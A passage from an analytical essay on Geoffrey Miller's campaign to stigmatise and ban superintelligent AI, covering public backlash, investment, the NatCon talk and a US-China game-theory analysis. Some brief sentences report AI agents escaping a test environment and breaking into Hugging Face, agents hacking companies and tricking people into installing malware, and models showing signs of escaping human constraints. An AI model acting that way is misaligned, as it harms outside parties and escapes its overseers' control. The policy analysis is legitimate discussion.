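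Voters worried about water, electricity, land and noise, as they might with a large factory. Miller's theory requires people to think that AI is evil, and there is some evidence of this too. Introducing a 2026 guest post by the psychologist Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht wrote that her research shows attitudes to AI shifting from preference to a judgment of good against evil. Qureshi, summarizing an interview with a writer who has talked at length with AI researchers, attributed the backlash more to distrust of corporate power than to technical concerns. That distrust could support Miller's campaign, but it could also lead people to demand public ownership of AI or a share of the profits.

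Data centers are part of the supply that AI companies need, and opposition has stopped some projects. Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers* describes how hundreds of protesters pressed city leaders into voting down a Michigan project called Solstice. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, residents voted by about two to one to require public approval before the city gives tax breaks to large developments. Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) notes that the vote came too late to affect the $15 billion OpenAI and Oracle project that prompted it. Miller expected suppliers to withdraw out of shame, but in these cases the developers are willing to build and the opposition comes from neighbors. A company that loses one site can also look for another.

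Funding has grown instead. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November 2026 by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press report, called it the largest share offering on record and mentioned growing public unease about AI. The shares still rose 17% on the first day. An offering that large requires banks and lawyers, so the kinds of firms Miller expected to refuse such work were still doing it. Anthropic also has no parent company that could sell it to repair its own reputation.

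Investors know about the backlash. In May, Axios found that SpaceX had warned in its prospectus that social unrest or government prohibitions could harm its AI business. The investment bank Jefferies told clients that opposition to data centers was "sapping confidence". SpaceX still raised about $75 billion in June. Miller needed investors to be ashamed to invest in AI, but they seem to treat public anger as one more financial risk to weigh against expected profits.

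Shame hasn't made talent scarce either. Meta offered a few top researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and 600 OpenAI employees sold shares worth $6.6 billion, an average of $11 million each. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes companies repeatedly paying to recruit or keep the same small circle of people. Miller says that AI companies pay employees so much that they ignore their ethical qualms. If so, the money may also make up for losing some friends. An OpenAI alignment researcher who read Miller's plea for stigma doubted that it would work, comparing it to the animal-rights group PETA's efforts to promote veganism. That is one man's opinion, and people under social pressure may not admit that it affects them.

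Many AI researchers are worried, but for other reasons. In July 2026 employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the day it appeared, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the signatures made that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that this meant preparing to coordinate later, not changing speed now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they didn't want a pause.

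In their public comments, signatories wrote about competition, cyberattacks and losing control of AI. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of the base models behind Claude, wrote that a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society". He signed while continuing to do the work. Some people have presumably refused such jobs for reasons of conscience, as one of Miller's LessWrong readers suggested, and they wouldn't appear on any list of employees. But their own view of the risk would explain that choice without any fear of ostracism.

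Law has tightened somewhat, mostly in response to what AI systems did or could do. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws cited reports of AI agents hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. According to Nolan, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another. These measures restricted the use of finished models but did not stop the companies from developing new ones. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a nationwide moratorium on data centers, which would go much further.

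An accident slowed development more directly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This partly answers the worry that only narrow AI would cause alarm, since the agents came from the kind of laboratory Miller wants to close. But OpenAI was responding to a security failure, not to people shunning its staff.

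None of this refutes Miller's forecast, which runs until 2043. He predicted that severe stigma would stop AI development, but so far there is only widespread dislike. Investment has grown along with that dislike, so the stigma would probably have to become far stronger before money and talent ran short, and this would have to happen before AGI arrives. One signatory, Michael Tontchev of Meta, expects superhuman AI within three to ten years, or by 2036 at the latest. Counting from 2023, Miller's estimate puts a backlash over lost jobs between 2028 and 2043.

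## Could a ban win over American conservatives and hold with China?

Miller wants public disgust to come before any law against ASI, but legislators would still have to pass one. In September 2025 Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress. Miller complained that most AI safety campaigners leaned left and were ignoring possible allies on the right. He knew that technology investors had influence in the White House, but many conservative politicians had also publicly expressed concern about AI. So he went to NatCon, which had about 1,200 registered attendees, including many administration staff. Vice President JD Vance had become known partly through speeches at earlier conferences, and Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, spoke that year.

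### Five things ASI would ruin

Miller posted the full text of his talk, "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything", online in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025). He began with the threat to human survival. He said that nobody understands how today's large neural networks work, and that reading one network's trillion or so connection weights aloud would take a person about 130,000 years. But he had noticed that many people seem "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if ASI left everyone alive.

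Miller argued that education would suffer because students already use AI to avoid learning, and because ASI tutors would teach children the values of the companies that trained them. He described those values as leftist, secular and globalist. He compared ASIs to immigrants who would multiply into the billions, never assimilate and take every job. He said retraining would be useless because an ASI could learn any new job faster than a person, and that families would live on welfare funded by taxes on AI companies. He put the cost at perhaps $20 trillion a year and asked how many generations the companies would keep paying it.

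He said ASI would ruin marriage by offering partners so attentive that young people would lose interest in human ones. He said it would also ruin religion, because AI developers had put the coming superintelligence in God's place.

Stopping all ASI development would not keep students from cheating or people from forming attachments to chatbots, because both already happen with ordinary language models. Miller's arguments about extinction and permanent unemployment are much stronger reasons for a ban.

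An EA Forum commenter asked whether Miller opposed atheism and transhumanism (the use of technology to change human nature), and thought it would be manipulative to pretend to. Miller replied that he had been an atheist for decades and was now an agnostic, and that he objected only to people who want machines to replace humanity, not to modest genetic selection. But at NatCon he had called ASI developers "apostates to our faith". He does call himself a conservative and a patriot, so he wasn't simply pretending to share his audience's views, but he spoke as a member of a faith he doesn't hold.

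### An argument with Palantir

Hours after his talk, Miller took the microphone at a panel on heroism to challenge Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to governments and companies. Sankar had just compared technology founders to the Founding Fathers. Nguyen reports in *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*, an article for The Verge, that Miller told Sankar that people in the AI industry were mostly "globalist, secular, liberal, feminized transhumanists" who wanted mass unemployment and planned a form of communism based on a universal basic income.

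Sankar agreed with Miller that Silicon Valley's secular culture had filled a "God-shaped hole" with belief in AGI. But he said that it was too late to stop AI, that it did not have to lead to a transhumanist future, and that it was an American achievement that could promote American values. A conservative can therefore accept much of Miller's complaint about religion and still want to build the technology.

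The speakers and audience were closer to Miller's view. Nguyen found that nearly half the panels dealt explicitly with technology and that almost every speaker distrusted the industry. Some speakers were unmoved even by the prospect of China winning. The crowd applauded when Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, said he did not want people in Silicon Valley making decisions for Americans. Miller thought his own talk had gone well, citing good questions and interest from conservative media, including Bannon's programme.

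Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House who also spoke at the conference, was less pleased. He said one could reasonably discuss making chatbots safer for children, but not with people whose real aim was "a sort of religious war against technology and technologists". He was describing the wider movement, though Miller's talk fits the description.

### Would the allies stay?

Many of the complaints at NatCon were about censorship, addictive apps, pornography and the decline of learning. A LessWrong reader went through a list of them and concluded that almost none were directly relevant to AI safety. Another reader was content for conservatives to oppose AGI "for whatever reason", a practical attitude that depends on the reason lasting.

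The commenter dr_s doubted that it would. He suspected that much of the anger came from chatbots disagreeing with conservatives, and that it would fade if a leading AI company trained its model to agree with them. He also thought the movement followed Trump personally, so Trump could end its opposition by changing his mind. Miller asked him how many Trump supporters he had actually talked to about AI safety. The question was fair, since dr_s was relying on press quotations, but it didn't refute his argument. Ball said that social conservatives had trusted Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, until Musk released a sexual version of it. This supports dr_s, because it suggests that many of them objected to particular products more than to powerful AI.

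Trump has not taken Miller's side since. In September 2026 he said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Conservative voters may disagree with him, but a ban would need his signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong writer, liked the idea of talking to conservatives in their own terms and had expected to praise the talk. But he thought Miller had demonized everyone connected with AI, "including much of the AI safety community itself". Miller had listed rationalists, the people LessWrong is for, among those who treat ASI as a god. Sotala expected conservatives who believed Miller to dismiss many of the people who know most about the danger. Miller answered that stigma was "the main lever of social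 power that we have". He saw "zero prospect" of technical safety work slowing AI down, and said companies often used it to look responsible.

This explains why Miller would shame people at AI companies, including safety researchers, but not why he should turn his audience against rationalists who want the same halt. Another reader defended the talk by arguing that its main argument, the risk of extinction, came from the AI safety community.

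Sotala also feared that the talk would make AI a partisan issue. If conservatives hear that AI is a weapon for liberals, liberals may decide they want it. Miller said he was trying to avoid this by appealing to what each side already cares about, such as marriage for conservatives and inequality for liberals. Sotala agreed with the method but not with the language. He suggested telling conservatives that even liberals were worried about what chatbots do to relationships, which would present the issue as common ground. That wording would work better with a mixed audience, which Miller's talk could reach because he posted it publicly after ending it with a warning against letting "our political enemies" summon demons.

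### The dispute over his posts on X

When a reader described Miller as a member of the community in good standing, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed, saying that Miller had broken too many norms of reasonable discussion, especially on X. Miller replied that X was for "influence, persuasion, and impact", which AI safety campaigners needed, and that he adapted his style to X, podcasts, LessWrong and academic work.

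Habryka called Miller's posts overly aggressive even by the standards of X. Miller answered that aggression looked like the gunman who had just shot dead the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. He said biologists use the word only for physical attacks. Habryka pointed out that they also use it for threats animals make without touching each other.

Habryka also alleged that Miller had posted calls for violence. Another participant searched briefly and found none, only posts in which Miller mostly spoke against violence. Miller said that, as far as he could remember, none of his 80,000 posts called for it. Habryka searched for five minutes, said he had found nothing that obviously crossed the line, and apologized in case he was wrong. This evidence doesn't support the allegation, although nobody had read all 80,000 posts.

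Habryka's complaint about insults is harder to dismiss, and it matters because Miller's campaign needs people like him. Habryka already wanted those responsible for building AGI to face stigma and financial pressure. If Miller's manner drives away someone who agrees with him that much, it may also drive away people who agree with him less.

### Racing off a cliff

Conservatives who come to favor a ban will still ask what happens if China refuses to join. One LessWrong reader doubted that nationalists, some of whom want the US to leave the United Nations, would push for joint control of computing power with Beijing. Miller told Shapira that whoever builds ASI first loses, along with everybody else, so two countries that understand the danger only have to agree not to build it. At NatCon he said the two countries were racing "off a cliff" rather than up a mountain. He thought Xi Jinping might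 realize that the Communist Party would have to give up all its power to an "ASI-emperor".

He also told Shapira in July 2025 that China's leaders are on average smarter and more far-sighted than America's, and that the American AI industry's talk about China is ignorant and xenophobic. He said he had grown much more optimistic about cooperation over the previous year.

Miller denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither cheated. Whether he is right depends on how dangerous each side thinks ASI is. Suppose, using invented numbers that are not Miller's, that without any danger each country gets 3 if both stop and 2 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If building ASI has a probability p of ending in a catastrophe that leaves everyone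 with nothing, both countries' expected payoffs are multiplied by (1 − p) whenever either one builds.

| What one country gets | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It builds alone | 4 | 3.6 | 2 |
| Both build | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Only the other builds | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

At a 10% risk, building alone is worth 3.6 to a side and stopping together is worth 3, so each side is tempted to cheat. If the other side builds, building is still better, at 1.8 compared with 0.9 for stopping. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement would fail unless cheating were punished.

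At 50%, building alone yields only 2, so a country that trusts the other to stop should stop as well. This holds for any p above 25%, the point where 4 × (1 − p) equals 3. Miller's estimates are far above that, so on these numbers he is right that this is not a prisoner's dilemma. But if the other country builds, building yields 1 and holding back yields 0.5. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both countries stop and one where both build.

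Miller told his NatCon audience that there would be "no temptation to defect" from a global ban once the major powers understood that building ASI was suicide. That requires both the United States and China to understand it. If Washington puts the risk at 50% and Beijing puts it at 10%, Beijing will want to build, and Washington will expect this and want to build too.

Each country must also believe that the other has really stopped. With the same payoffs, a country that puts the risk at 30% should stop only if it is at least 78% sure that the other has stopped. At 50% it needs to be about 33% sure, and at 90% only about 4%. The more dangerous both sides think ASI is, the less they have to trust each other, which helps Miller's case. But a government that is only moderately worried would want strong evidence before it stopped.

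The example may be unfair to Miller because it assumes that two countries building ASI are no more dangerous than one, when racing could make both careless. If the risk is 50% with one builder and more than 75% with two, a country is better off holding back even if its rival goes ahead. Miller could then defend stopping even without an agreement, though he would have to show that a second competitor adds that much danger.

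### What Washington and Beijing believe

Trump has described the contest in almost the opposite way from Miller. On a trip to Ireland in September 2026, he said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). He said some guardrails might be possible but thought people were warning of things that "won't happen". He also believes the US is well ahead, which makes building alone look like an achievable goal.

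Chinese officials seemed to have other worries that month. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times (*AI Armageddon looks different from China*, 2026) that China had rejected American "fearmongering" about rogue AI and was more afraid of people using AI to tear society apart. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), Puel argues that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. That need could make Xi receptive to Miller's point about an ASI-emperor, but it could also make him want the most powerful AI he thinks the Party can control.

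Two months later, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay that came much closer to Miller's view of the danger. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide, 青原 (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

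The essay is good evidence that the idea is respectable in Beijing, but weaker evidence that China would stop. The author does not call for a slowdown and wants room for industry to experiment. The author also says that AI might threaten survival without claiming that the risk is above 25%, or any other number. As jacquesthibs notes, some readers may take the essay as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy.

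青原 blames unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs, and says that falling trust between great powers has held up work on military AI and joint risk assessment. The proposed remedy is to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Such projects might make officials more willing to talk, but they would not show either government which AI systems the other was training.

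American analysts have similar doubts. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) notes that both countries have an interest in keeping rogue systems from getting loose, but questions whether either would trust the other to follow the rules. An expert in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* thinks China has little willingness to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thinks Beijing has a reason to want rules, because it fears that American companies will develop powerful cyber tools and leave Chinese networks exposed, but also hopes to use AI agents to leap ahead.

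*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a halt to dangerous advances in AI that would preserve access to current, safe applications. This exemption resembles Miller's for narrow AI. Inspectors could count the specialized chips that large training runs need, but they would find it much harder to detect a few researchers working out how to get the same result with fewer chips.

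The US and Chinese governments have at least kept talking. On 26 September 2026 they agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Trump told reporters the same day that he would "rather not integrate" with China on the technology, because the US was leading. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short account of the meeting adds little detail. Neither leader is known to have offered to stop developing any form of AI.

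Miller told Shapira that people who make AI safety material should translate it into Mandarin and Cantonese. The translations would reach a Chinese AI industry that talks openly about AI improving itself. One company, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but not yet ASI.
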